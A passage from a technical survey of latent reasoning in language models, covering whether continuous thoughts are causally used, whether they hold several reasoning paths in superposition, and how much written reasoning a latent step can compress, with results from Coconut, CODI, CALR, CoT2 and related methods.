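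They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For example, if the crosswords took 12 minutes each, the 30 should become 36. With Coconut on GPT-2, 67% of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed all three such checks. This shows that the thoughts change correctly with the question, but not that the answer depends on the thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim otherwise.

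### Two ways to fail

*CALR* compares two earlier systems that learn from pictures of written solutions. Render-of-Thought (RoT) trains continuous thoughts to match an image encoder's vectors for such a picture, while DLR uses codes from a finite list. The table shows the accuracy of both systems and the paper's own method on 300 GSM8K problems after various changes to the input.

| Change | RoT | DLR | CALR |
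|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Thoughts from another problem | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| Same thoughts for every problem | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 1.0% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| Thoughts deleted | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Question deleted, thoughts kept | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |

RoT needed thoughts to be present, but thoughts from another problem worked as well as its own, much as the chess model worked equally well with one fixed vector. On the full test set, RoT scored 37.8%, while the same base model trained to answer immediately scored 26.2%. This gain probably came from the training or from extra computation at the thought positions, since constant thoughts worked as well as RoT's own.

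Changing DLR's codes in any way hardly affected its answers. Yet the text that a decoder produced from those codes contained 53% of the solution's arithmetic steps, compared with 13% of the steps in a different problem's solution. This fits the bypass argument, in which the codes come to encode much of their target but the model doesn't use them to answer.

The decoder recovered only 1% of the steps from RoT's thoughts and 74% from CALR's, but CALR had an advantage because its training used the same decoder.

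### A reader that cannot see the question

CALR prevents the bypass by hiding the question from the part of the system that answers. An image encoder first turns a picture of the written solution into 256 vectors, which a small network compresses to 32. A second component, the reader, learns to produce the answer and the written solution from those 32 vectors alone. The researchers then freeze the reader and train a generator to produce 32 thoughts from the question. If $r$ is the frozen reader and $q$ is a separate frozen decoder, the generator's loss is

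$$-\log r(y\mid z)-\eta\log r(C\mid z)-\lambda\log q(C\mid z).$$

The question enters this loss only through $z$, so the reader can get information about the problem only from the thoughts. In the version tested above, the model also has its own reader, which sees the question at test time. During training, the researchers hid the question from that reader for all examples at first and for 30% of them later.

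On the full GSM8K test set, CALR scored 63.8%, compared with 48.0% for DLR and 81.2% for written reasoning. Versions of CALR that did not generate the thoughts in sequence scored 39.7% without the frozen reader and decoder, 46.8% with them, and 52.2% when the model's own reader also had to work without the question on some examples. Generating the thoughts in four blocks of eight, with each block based on the earlier ones, added another 11.6 points.

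Hiding the question doesn't ensure that the thoughts contain reasoning. For the egg problem, the reader's answer loss could be low even if the thoughts contained only the answer, 18. To test whether the model used intermediate results, the researchers replaced the second block of thoughts with one from a problem that had the same final answer but a different first result. They then had the model regenerate the third and fourth blocks.

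For the egg problem, a suitable partner would be a problem whose solution ends with 6\*3=18. If the replaced block contains 6 and the model continues with the egg problem's own last step, it should get 6\*2=12, the answer to neither problem. On two sets of 120 problem pairs, the model gave the predicted answer 75.0% and 80.0% of the time. When the researchers changed the block only in the reader's input, without regenerating the later blocks, the rate was 0.8%. So the model did the remaining arithmetic in the later thoughts, using the result in the second block. This is unusually direct evidence of reasoning inside continuous thoughts, though the pairs had to meet several conditions, so the rates may not hold for GSM8K as a whole.

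Luo and colleagues tried another remedy on models that reason about images. They first tested four existing 7-billion-parameter models on 100 examples each. Removing, swapping or shuffling the image-like vectors usually lowered the probability of the model's answer less than doing the same to the written text between them. Their method, AnchorSim, makes each prediction normally and again with the visual information hidden, and trains the first prediction to differ from the second. It also trains the model to match a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the correct answer.

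AnchorSim raised the base model's average over nine benchmarks by 13.5 points, and changing the vectors then affected its answers. But the paper's introduction says that both the input image and the generated vectors are hidden for the second prediction. A model could therefore reduce part of this loss by relying more on the original image.

### Are the tests too easy?

One possible explanation for the ProsQA results is that the task doesn't need intermediate thoughts, because the chains are short enough that GPT-2 may be able to follow them to the end while it reads the question. The earlier version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper suggests this, alongside the effect of training on written solutions. The two explanations are compatible. Although ProsQA is hard to learn from answers alone, a model trained on the written steps may no longer need any thoughts.

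This explains why removing the thoughts has so little effect on ProsQA and a larger one on arithmetic. It doesn't explain why Jin and colleagues' Coconut model rarely switched its answer when they edited ProsQA problems to make the other option correct. A model that followed the whole chain internally should have switched, so theirs must have relied partly on something else.

The reply also can't explain the results of RoT and DLR. Their base model gets 81.2% on GSM8K with written reasoning, 33 points more than DLR and 43 more than RoT, so useful thoughts could have helped on many problems.

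## Do continuous thoughts hold several reasoning paths or commit to one?

A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one next step at a time, but a continuous thought is a vector, which could in principle hold several possible steps at once. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, suggested that its thoughts work like a breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a network one level at a time. If so, continuous thoughts could do something that written reasoning can't, besides saving tokens.

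Take a network with six nodes and the links r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c, b→d and f→a. The question is whether d or f can be reached from r. Let $V_k$ be the set of nodes within $k$ moves of r. The simplest version of the hypothesis is that the thought after $k$ steps is a scaled sum of those nodes' embeddings:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_k|}}\sum_{v\in V_k} e(v).$$

So $z_1$ contains r, a and b, and $z_2$ also contains c and d. The model can answer d, because d is in the sum and f isn't. A model that writes its reasoning has to choose between a and b first. If it chooses a, it reaches a dead end at c and has to go back.

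Holding several reasoning paths in one continuous thought is called superposition. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers use the same word differently, to mean that a network stores many features in overlapping directions.

The sum contains the nodes the search has reached but not the routes to them, so $z_2$ doesn't show whether the search reached c through a or through b. The route doesn't matter for reachability, but it would for arithmetic. A solver of the egg problem could start with 16-3=13 or with 3+4=7. A thought that held only 13 and 7 would not show that 4 must still be subtracted from 13, while 7 must be subtracted from 16.

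### A two-layer model that searches in parallel

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao et al., 2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can produce exactly these sums. The prompt lists every link as a start node, an end node and a marker. In the first layer, each marker copies its link's two nodes into separate parts of its own vector. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start node it contains and adds the end nodes to itself. In the example, $z_1$ contains a and b, so it attends to a→c, b→c and b→d and adds c and d.

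The new sum weights the nodes unevenly because c is added twice. It also contains traces of irrelevant nodes because softmax attention is never exactly zero. The layer's feedforward network therefore removes every node whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal. At the end, the model adds the two candidate answers to the last thought, and the reachable one gets the highest score because the thought already contained it.

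The number of thoughts needed is at most about the network's diameter, $D$, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes. For written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth, the best known guarantee is on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, and $n^2$ is 529 for the average ProsQA network of 23 nodes. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and the researchers list such a proof as future work. A model that could always pick the right branch would need to write only the path itself, which averages 3.8 links in ProsQA. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, also find that latent reasoning has an advantage in parallel computation, but that written reasoning can do approximate counting and sampling because its tokens are random.

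The construction also gives every node its own direction at right angles to all the others, so the vectors need at least as many entries as there are nodes. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 entries per vector, so its token embeddings can't all be at right angles to one another.

To see whether training finds a similar solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from random weights on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. In stage $i$, the model produced $i$ thoughts and then had to predict the $i$-th node on the written path. It reached nearly perfect accuracy. Two-layer models got about 75%, both with written reasoning and with no reasoning, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%.

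The next table shows how much attention the trained model's thoughts paid to different links in the second layer.

| Where the link starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A newly reached node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| A newly reached node, with the link on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

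The model attended to links on wrong branches far more than to links it couldn't have reached, so it was following several branches in parallel. But it increasingly favored the correct path. A link on that path got 1.2 times the average attention for newly reached nodes at the first step and 3.7 times by the fourth.

### Why one demonstrated path can be enough

The model kept several paths even though the training data showed only one per problem. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, explains why using a simplified version of the second layer. The explanation centers on $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it contains. The model ignores these links when $\mu=0$, and nodes with many incoming links crowd out the rest when $\mu$ is very large.

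Let $d_v$ be the number of links into node $v$ from nodes already in the thought, and $p_v$ the probability that the model gives $v$ as the next node. If the demonstrated next node is $v^*$, training changes $\mu$ at a rate proportional to

$$d_{v^*} - \sum_v p_v\, d_v .$$

So $\mu$ grows only while the demonstrated node has more incoming links than the average node the model predicts. In the six-node network, suppose the thought contains r, a and b and the demonstrated next node is d. Node d has one incoming link and c has two, so beyond a certain point a larger $\mu$ raises c's probability and lowers d's. The expression is zero at $\mu\approx 0.89$, where c has a probability of 21% and d has 13%. With $\mu=10$, c would have about 99% and d only 0.3%. Training stops at $\mu\approx 0.89$, and both nodes stay in the thought.

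The result depends on which node the path goes through. If the demonstrated node has the most incoming links, as c does here, $\mu$ grows without limit. It also grows without limit under a loss that scores the total probability of all reachable nodes. The model can minimize this loss by putting all the probability on c, even though the loss seems better suited to training a parallel search.

In experiments, the model's preference for links from newly reached nodes rose and then leveled off after about 125 passes through the data, as the theory predicts. It kept rising when the model was trained with a version of the total-probability loss. After training with only one and two thoughts, the model also expanded the search correctly at its third and fourth thoughts. The proof covers less than the experiments because it uses attention without softmax and assumes that the first layer already copies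 the links and that the earlier thoughts are already superpositions.

### Targets that contain several paths

Training can also encourage superposition directly. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT2, in which each thought is an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the model's token probabilities. CoT2 trains those probabilities to match a target built from several reasoning paths at once.

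One of their tasks is the sign problem also used to test MUX, where the model puts a plus or minus before each number to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is -2-1+4=1. An ordinary written solution would give the running totals -2, -3 and 1. With all eight combinations of signs, the target for the first thought is half 2 and half -2, and the target for the second is a quarter each of -3, -1, 1 and 3. The last target is just the answer, 1. If $\alpha^*_t$ is the target at step $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the model's prediction, the loss is

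$$-\sum_t\sum_v \alpha^*_{t,v}\log \alpha_{t,v}.$$

The researchers can also include only the best $B$ paths, and setting $B=1$ is the same as training on the written solution. They trained small models from random weights on four-number problems, each with 16 combinations. The table gives accuracy by $B$ and vector size.

| Paths in the target | 16 entries | 24 entries | 32 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
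| 1 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

Holding more paths helped when the vector was large enough. With 16 entries, holding the full set of paths did no better than holding one. With 32 entries, CoT2 reached 98.9% on the sign problem and 93.4% on ProsQA, compared with 92.6% and 90.0% for Coconut.

These targets require a program that can list the alternative paths, which is easy for sums and small networks but not for word problems. Suleymanzade and colleagues argue that MUX's weighted targets let a parallel search emerge from ordinary step-by-step supervision. Their proof shows that such thoughts can represent and update several hypotheses, but it does not show that training on one written solution makes them do so.

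Gozeten and colleagues also prove that averaging $K$ sampled tokens at each step estimates the final answer probabilities about as well as $K$ separate written attempts. The proof assumes that a model given a mixture of tokens predicts the same mixture of what it would predict for each token alone:

$$p\Big(\cdot \,\Big|\, \sum_j \alpha_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, p(\cdot \mid e_j).$$

A model trained on mixtures might learn to behave this way. Models trained only on text mostly don't.

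### Mixtures fed to ordinary language models

Soft Thinking needs no training. At each step, it feeds an existing language model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it alongside models fine-tuned with Coconut and models trained from scratch with Coconut.

At regular points in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, Kim and colleagues replaced the mixture of token embeddings with the embedding of its most probable token. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and the predictions in the middle layers were also almost the same. They cite another analysis of Soft Thinking that similarly found that the most probable token largely determined what came next.

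But there was little mixing to begin with. The mixing weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as two tokens weighted 95.5% and 4.5%. Many of the mixtures also combined tokens such as two kinds of bracket, which are not alternative lines of reasoning.

For a stronger test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The entropy of the trained model's predictions fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were mixed, but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The fall developed gradually across Pythia's training checkpoints, so it seems to come from learning to predict the next token.

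*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) tested newer models with a question about color. The input contained one vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and the model had to name its color in one word. A model that preserved these proportions would answer red half the time. The prediction was 99.5% red, averaged over six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question.

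To follow the loss through the layers, Backour mixed two tokens with weights $w$ and $1-w$ and measured where the resulting hidden state $h(w)$ fell between the states for each token alone:

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\, h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

If the model preserves the mixture, $\alpha(w)=w$. Backour turned the average error into a score that is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 if the model always jumps to the token with the larger share. At the last layer, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13. With random weights, the same models scored 0.82 and 0.61. So the architecture distorts mixtures somewhat, and training makes the distortion much worse. The gap between trained and random-weight models was generally wider for larger models.

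### When feedback destroys a mixture

Backour also shows that a mixture can collapse even in a model whose layers preserve it perfectly, because each step applies a softmax and feeds the result back. Suppose a thought mixes tokens A and B, with a share $w$ for A, and let $u=2w-1$, so that $u$ is 0 for an equal mixture and 1 for pure A. If neither token has an overall advantage, the next step gives

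$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right).$$

$L$ measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. When $L=4$, each token makes its own continuation about 55 times as probable as the other's.

The behavior changes at $L=2$. With $L=4$, a 55/45 mixture becomes about 97/3 after five steps. With $L=1$, mixtures of 70/30 and 30/70 both end up within one percentage point of 50/50 after five steps, so the thought still looks like a mixture but contains almost no information about which option was ahead.

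In rollouts from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, $L$ was mostly above 2, so the larger share usually took over. Backour then divided the scores by a temperature before the softmax, which lowers $L$. This stopped one option from taking over, but only by pushing different mixtures toward the same balanced state. With more than two options, keeping the shares fixed generally requires a context-dependent correction, and the information this correction needs can grow with the number of options.

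Zhu and colleagues' construction avoids the problem because its feedforward network resets the weights to equal at every step, so a small lead can't build up. It is also unclear how much of Backour's analysis applies to Coconut and CODI, because both feed back a hidden state without a softmax, and their training can change how later layers respond to it. Only tests on trained models can show whether they hold several paths.

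### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which hardly needed their thoughts on ProsQA, showed no sign of a search that kept several branches open.

The small models trained from random weights did show signs of such a search. On a symbolic version of ProsQA, the correct next node was the most probable at each intermediate step, but wrong neighbors of the current node also kept substantial probability. This remained true when the researchers first trained the model on written solutions, though it then favored the correct node slightly more. So learning to predict written steps doesn't by itself rule out superposition. But these models learned only a 40-token vocabulary and one task, which is very different from pretraining on a large body of text.

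Width mattered more than depth. The table compares models with about 15 million parameters each, averaged over three runs.

| Layers and vector size | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 768 entries | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 layers, 544 entries | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 layers, 384 entries | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 layers, 320 entries | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide models relied on their continuous thoughts, while the deep, narrow ones hardly used them and were less accurate. This agrees with CoT2's results on vector size, but the width a model needs depends on the setup. None of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' models with vectors of 64 entries or fewer got above 68.3%, whereas Gozeten and colleagues' Coconut model reached 90.0% on ProsQA with 32 entries. That model received the network as a structured list of embeddings, which may have made the task easier.

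Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. This is a weak requirement, because a model that writes out its reasoning also has such a hidden state just before it picks a token. A continuous thought would be distinctive if later steps kept working with the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues' attention scores are better evidence of this, because they show later thoughts attending to links that lead onward from the wrong branches. A more direct test would be to remove one branch from a thought and check whether only the nodes beyond that branch disappear from the next thought.

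### Sampling what comes after a thought

GSM8K has no network to check the thoughts against, so Cui and colleagues examined the text the model writes after them. They used the GPT-2 version of Coconut they had trained on a mixture of stages, because it can still write out the remaining steps after a few latent ones. They ran it for one to five latent steps, then sampled 100 text continuations. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of steps in text, always choosing the most probable token, and sampled 100 continuations after those.

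The first pair of columns below gives the average number of different next steps among the 100 samples. The second pair gives the share of problems where at least one sample had the correct answer, and the third gives accuracy when the most common answer is used as the final answer.

| Steps before sampling | Next steps: latent | Written | Any correct: latent | Written | Majority: latent | Written |
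|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 78.6% | 55.3% | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 75.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 70.4% | 45.9% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

Latent steps left many more continuations open. As the steps progressed, the number of different next steps rose slightly and then fell, while the number of different final answers fell throughout, from 28.4 to 15.8. A breadth-first search should instead accumulate possibilities as it goes deeper. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model discards some paths along the way, which they call implicit pruning.

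The fall is weaker evidence for pruning than it may seem. Most of these problems have fewer than six steps, so after five latent steps usually only the answer is left to write. Even a complete search of an arithmetic problem would narrow at that point, because different correct routes lead to the same number. The written continuations also became less varied, by a much larger proportion.

It is also doubtful that the variety came from a search. The egg problem has perhaps three or four sensible first steps, and few school problems have 19 sensible next steps, so most of the samples must contain errors. Suppose a model has calculated the number of eggs left only roughly, and gives 9 a probability of 40%, with the rest spread over 7, 8, 10 and a dozen other numbers. One hundred samples would contain many different continuations, almost certainly including the correct one, even though the model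 followed only one line of reasoning.

The majority-vote results fit this explanation. After one step, the latent model's majority vote was as accurate as the written model's, but after five it was about four points worse. If the latent model had explored several routes correctly, many of its samples should have reached the same answer. Instead, a variety of wrong answers outnumbered the additional correct ones.

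The comparison also gives the latent steps an advantage on variety, because the written steps were fixed at the model's most probable choices before sampling began. This committed the model to one written solution. If that solution contained a mistake, few of the 100 continuations could recover, which explains why the share with any correct answer fell to 44.1%. Sampling the written steps as well would show how much variety text can preserve.

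### Competing answers to yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of many possible answers by using StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. One asks whether Aristotle used a laptop. They sampled each question repeatedly, kept the questions for which a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and estimated the probability of each answer at every latent step. Their score is the smaller of the two:

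$$\min\big(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}}\big).$$

It is 0.5 if the answers are equally likely and close to zero if the model strongly favors one.

The result depended on how Li and colleagues read the probabilities. When they evaluated yes and no in a fixed answer template, the score was low at every step, as if the model had committed to an answer early. When they placed the thought in a separate prompt and looked at the next token, the score was much higher and fell clearly only at the last step. CODI scored higher than Coconut with the second method. Li and colleagues suggest that the thoughts still contain support for the other answer after the model's output has settled on one.

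However, a thought that contained nothing about the question could also give yes and no equal probabilities, and it would get the highest possible score. The separate prompt may also be worse at extracting what the thought contains. The questions were chosen because the models' answers wavered, so they can't show how often thoughts hold competing answers in general. Even real competition between two answers is different from competition between two reasoning paths, since several paths can lead to the same answer.

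### What the training signal rewards

Training on one written solution rewards the model for keeping several paths when it can't tell which one the solution takes, and for committing to one when it can. Suppose the solution is equally likely to go next to node a or node b, and the model can't tell which. The lowest average loss it can get is 0.69, by giving each node a probability of one half. If it gives one of them 99% instead, its average loss is 2.3, because it is badly wrong half the time. Once the model can work out from the question which node leads to the answer, giving that node 99% lowers the loss to 0.01.

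This would explain why Zhu and colleagues' small models kept several branches while fine-tuned GPT-2 did not. Their models could find the neighbors of a node but couldn't reliably plan the whole path, whereas GPT-2 could identify the answer before its first thought. In that case, superposition under ordinary training is a response to uncertainty and should decrease as models get better at a task.

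Zhu and colleagues also trained a model whose label at each stage was a random node at the right distance from the start, so the labels for the thoughts gave no reason to prefer the correct path. Even so, the model was about as accurate as the original, and its thoughts favored the correct path to a similar degree. The final stage, which scores the answer, may have produced this preference, but the researchers leave the question open.

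Rewarding only the answer can also reduce superposition. Gozeten and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on single written solutions to the sign problem, forming each thought by averaging three sampled tokens. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.6%, while the entropy of the first thought's token probabilities fell from 0.37 to 0.06, meaning the model spread its probability over fewer tokens.

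Cui and colleagues sampled the final answer 100 times from each of four methods, with all the reasoning latent, and concluded that stronger supervision leaves less room for alternatives. The table gives the average number of different answers.

| Method | Supervision of the thoughts | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, mixed stages | Weak | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | Weak | 13.0 | 6.4 |
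| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.2 | 7.6 |

Coconut's answers varied the most with both models, and CoLaR's varied by far the least on GPT-2. But CODI, which has weak supervision, produced fewer different answers than SIM-CoT with both models. This is the most informative comparison in the table, because SIM-CoT here is CODI with a decodability loss added. The added supervision slightly increased the variety of answers.

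Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI more often goes straight from the question to the answer, which would leave it less to explore. Their noise test supports this only on GPT-2. On Llama, Coconut kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy than CODI, even though Coconut's answers were the most varied.

The variety of a model's answers is also a poor measure of how many paths a thought holds, because a model that more often puts high probability on the right answer will give fewer different ones. On Llama, CODI was more accurate than Coconut, 55.4% against 39.7%. Low variety can also come from confident mistakes. CoLaR on GPT-2 got 18.4% of the problems right, and 100 attempts raised the share with any correct answer only to 23.3%.

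## How much written reasoning can one latent step replace?

A continuous thought saves time if it replaces several written tokens, even if it holds only one path. The compression ratio is the number of written reasoning tokens divided by the number of latent steps that replace them. C-MTP sets this ratio in advance by averaging the embeddings of two to four tokens. CODI always uses six thoughts, so its ratio depends on the length of the written solutions.

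### What counts as a step

Shen and colleagues count CODI's six thoughts and the two markers around them as eight tokens. GPT-2's written solutions averaged 25.1 tokens when it was trained on equations and 62.1 when it was trained on sentences, which is 3.1 and 7.8 times as many tokens as CODI used. Without the markers, the ratios would be 4.2 and 10.4. CODI does the same amount of latent computation in both cases, so the ratio is higher for sentences only because the written solutions are longer.

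Written reasoning took 0.17 seconds per problem with equations and 0.36 with sentences, while CODI took 0.062 seconds. The paper reports speedups of 2.7 and 5.9 times, which are smaller than the compression ratios because every model also reads the question and writes the answer. A model that answers immediately takes 0.035 seconds, more than half of CODI's total.

A fixed number of latent thoughts replaces fewer written tokens on easy problems. Yerram and colleagues found that written solutions on SVAMP averaged only 13 tokens, about twice the number of thoughts CODI uses.

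Some papers also include the answer in the reported length. For Latent-SFT on GSM8K, *Latent-GRPO* lists an average length of 22.0, while *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 14.9 at identical accuracy. The two papers' lengths for the Latent-GRPO model also differ by 7.1 on GSM8K, and by 9.0 on GSM-Hard, where the answers are longer numbers. We would expect these gaps if the larger figures include the answer. Xie and colleagues state that their figures cover only the reasoning.

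The compression ratio also depends on the baseline. *Latent-GRPO* reports that written reasoning is 4.4 times as long as its latent reasoning on four arithmetic tests. But reinforcement learning had lengthened those written solutions from 63 to 94 tokens. The original written solutions are only 3.0 times as long as the latent reasoning.

### How much a vector can hold

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits of information, and 25 tokens carry at most about 390 bits. Real solutions contain much less, because many tokens are predictable. For example, the "9" after "16-3-4=" adds no information.

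A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can hold at most $d \cdot b$ bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use this to limit the number of tokens $L$ that one vector can store:

$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2's 768 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits, or 787 tokens. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation but count only the bits that survive noise. Even with one reliable bit per number, the vector could hold 768 bits, about twice what 25 tokens can carry.

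Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model and adjusted a single input vector for each text until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2, recovered 80 tokens, and the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 396 bits. Llama 3.2 1B recovered 512 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 1,568. The 8B model also recovered 792 tokens of random words, so it wasn't just predicting likely text.

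By this measure, one vector has room for a typical GSM8K-Aug solution. However, the search for that vector used the text itself and ran separately for each text, while a latent reasoning model has to produce its thoughts from the question. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that compress text without loss usually achieve a ratio of no more than about 10. Producing the vectors from the question is harder still. Ouali and colleagues' encoder stored whole solutions almost perfectly, but their generator's thoughts decoded to a correct answer only about half the time.

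A latent step is also limited by what the model can compute in one pass through its layers. One vector could store both equations of the egg problem, but to produce that vector in a single latent step, the model would have to do two calculations in one pass, with the second depending on the result of the first.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can fail to reproduce the stored text when it has to continue from its own output. The 99% figure assumes teacher forcing, and the remaining errors were mostly on the first two tokens. Without teacher forcing, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 0.2%. The researchers fixed this by adding one token at a time and continuing only when the model could reproduce the whole text so far. With this method, the 8B model could still store 1,438 tokens on average.

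But these vectors interfered with other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector before the text it encoded, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and the model almost completely lost the ability to generate correct answers. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored its performance. The researchers conclude that a vector can make a model reproduce a text without storing it in a form the model can use for other tasks. Continuous thoughts might be more useful, since training can reward them for leading to the answer, but we can't determine that from the capacity measurements.

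### More vectors per step

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with staged replacement and a decodability loss, varying the number of vectors that replaced each written step. The best accuracy was 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two, compared with 43.1% for written reasoning. Even one vector per written token didn't beat written reasoning.

With only one latent step, the second vector made almost no difference (35.1% versus 35.0%). The gap grew as more steps became latent, reaching 4.6 points by the eighth stage. If one vector were too small to hold a step, we might expect a gap from the beginning. The second vector also gives the model another pass through its layers for each latent step, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra computation from that of the extra capacity.

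CODI's accuracy peaked at six continuous thoughts. Shen and colleagues suggest that fewer can't represent all the steps, and that more are unnecessary for most problems and make the sequence harder to train.

They also tested a way to shorten reasoning without continuous thoughts. GPT-2 scored 34.0% when it learned to write only the intermediate results and 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. CODI's thoughts therefore seem to do more than list the results. But CODI also trains on the full written solutions, which the other two models never saw, and this may explain some of the difference.

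### Equations, sentences and full solutions

Most of these experiments use very short solutions. Yerram and colleagues show how much the style of the solution matters with a problem that asks how many dozen chocolates Bella has left after buying 18 packs of 12 and giving away 6 packs. As equations, the solution is 18\*12=216, 216-6\*12=144, 144/12=12. A second version puts each equation in a sentence. A third, written by Qwen2.5 1.5B, has numbered headings, repeats the facts in the question, and calculates the 72 chocolates given away as a separate step.

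To test the third style, they used MATH competition problems with solutions written by the model they were about to train. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B. CODI used six thoughts, and C-MTP used two tokens per thought.

| Written solutions and test | Average tokens | Written reasoning | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, GSM8K | 27 | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| Sentences, GSM8K | 70 | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
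| Full solutions, MATH | 350 | 23.8% | 8.5% | 7.4% |

On GSM8K, the latent methods kept 81% to 89% of the accuracy of written reasoning, but on MATH they kept only about a third. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 52.8% on MATH with written reasoning to 14.2% with C-MTP. CODI scored 12.4% with 6 thoughts, 14.5% with 10 and 13.0% with 20.

A high compression ratio can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's written solutions averaged 547 tokens. With six thoughts, CODI replaced about 91 tokens per thought, and with 20 thoughts it replaced about 27, but its accuracy was almost the same. C-MTP replaced only two tokens per thought and did no better.

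C-MTP has to predict the whole text, including the parts that don't matter, and its mistakes build up because it receives its own thoughts only at test time. If each thought had a 99% chance of being right and any mistake ruined the answer, a chain of 12 thoughts, the average for equations, would succeed 89% of the time, and a chain of 272, Qwen's average on MATH, 6% of the time.

Yerram and colleagues found that C-MTP usually got the words right on MATH but made arithmetic errors, dropped signs or wrote malformed expressions. In the sentence-style solutions, for example, it wrote 3\*3=99, predicting an extra 9 as the second token in the group. Larger groups did much less harm on CommonsenseQA than on MATH, which supports the idea that most of the damage comes from tokens that have to be exact.

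CODI avoids this mismatch because it produces its own thoughts during training. Having few thoughts also encourages it to leave out filler, which may be why it beat C-MTP on sentences. On MATH, however, those few thoughts must replace hundreds of tokens. Adding thoughts gives the model more capacity, but the teacher still supervises only the position before the answer, and the gradient must pass through more steps.

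The MATH results may also exaggerate the effect of solution style, because the problems were harder and there were far fewer of them. The researchers trained only on problems that the model had solved correctly. MATH has at most 12,000 training problems, so if Qwen solved them at the same rate as the test problems, about 6,400 were left, compared with 385,000 in GSM8K-Aug. The small training set hardly matters for written reasoning, since Qwen scored 53.5% before any fine-tuning, but the latent methods had to learn a new way of reasoning from it. Training on full-length solutions to GSM8K-Aug problems would show how much of the drop comes from style alone.

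### Longer solutions with less compression

Latent reasoning has worked better on long solutions when the compression was milder. *Latent-GRPO* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions of about 4,000 tokens. On four math and science tests, the model trained on written solutions averaged 29.9% accuracy with 4,798 tokens, while Latent-SFT averaged 27.0% with 1,309 latent steps. After reinforcement learning, the latent model averaged 41.7% with 1,649 steps, compared with 37.5% with 5,466 tokens for written reasoning.

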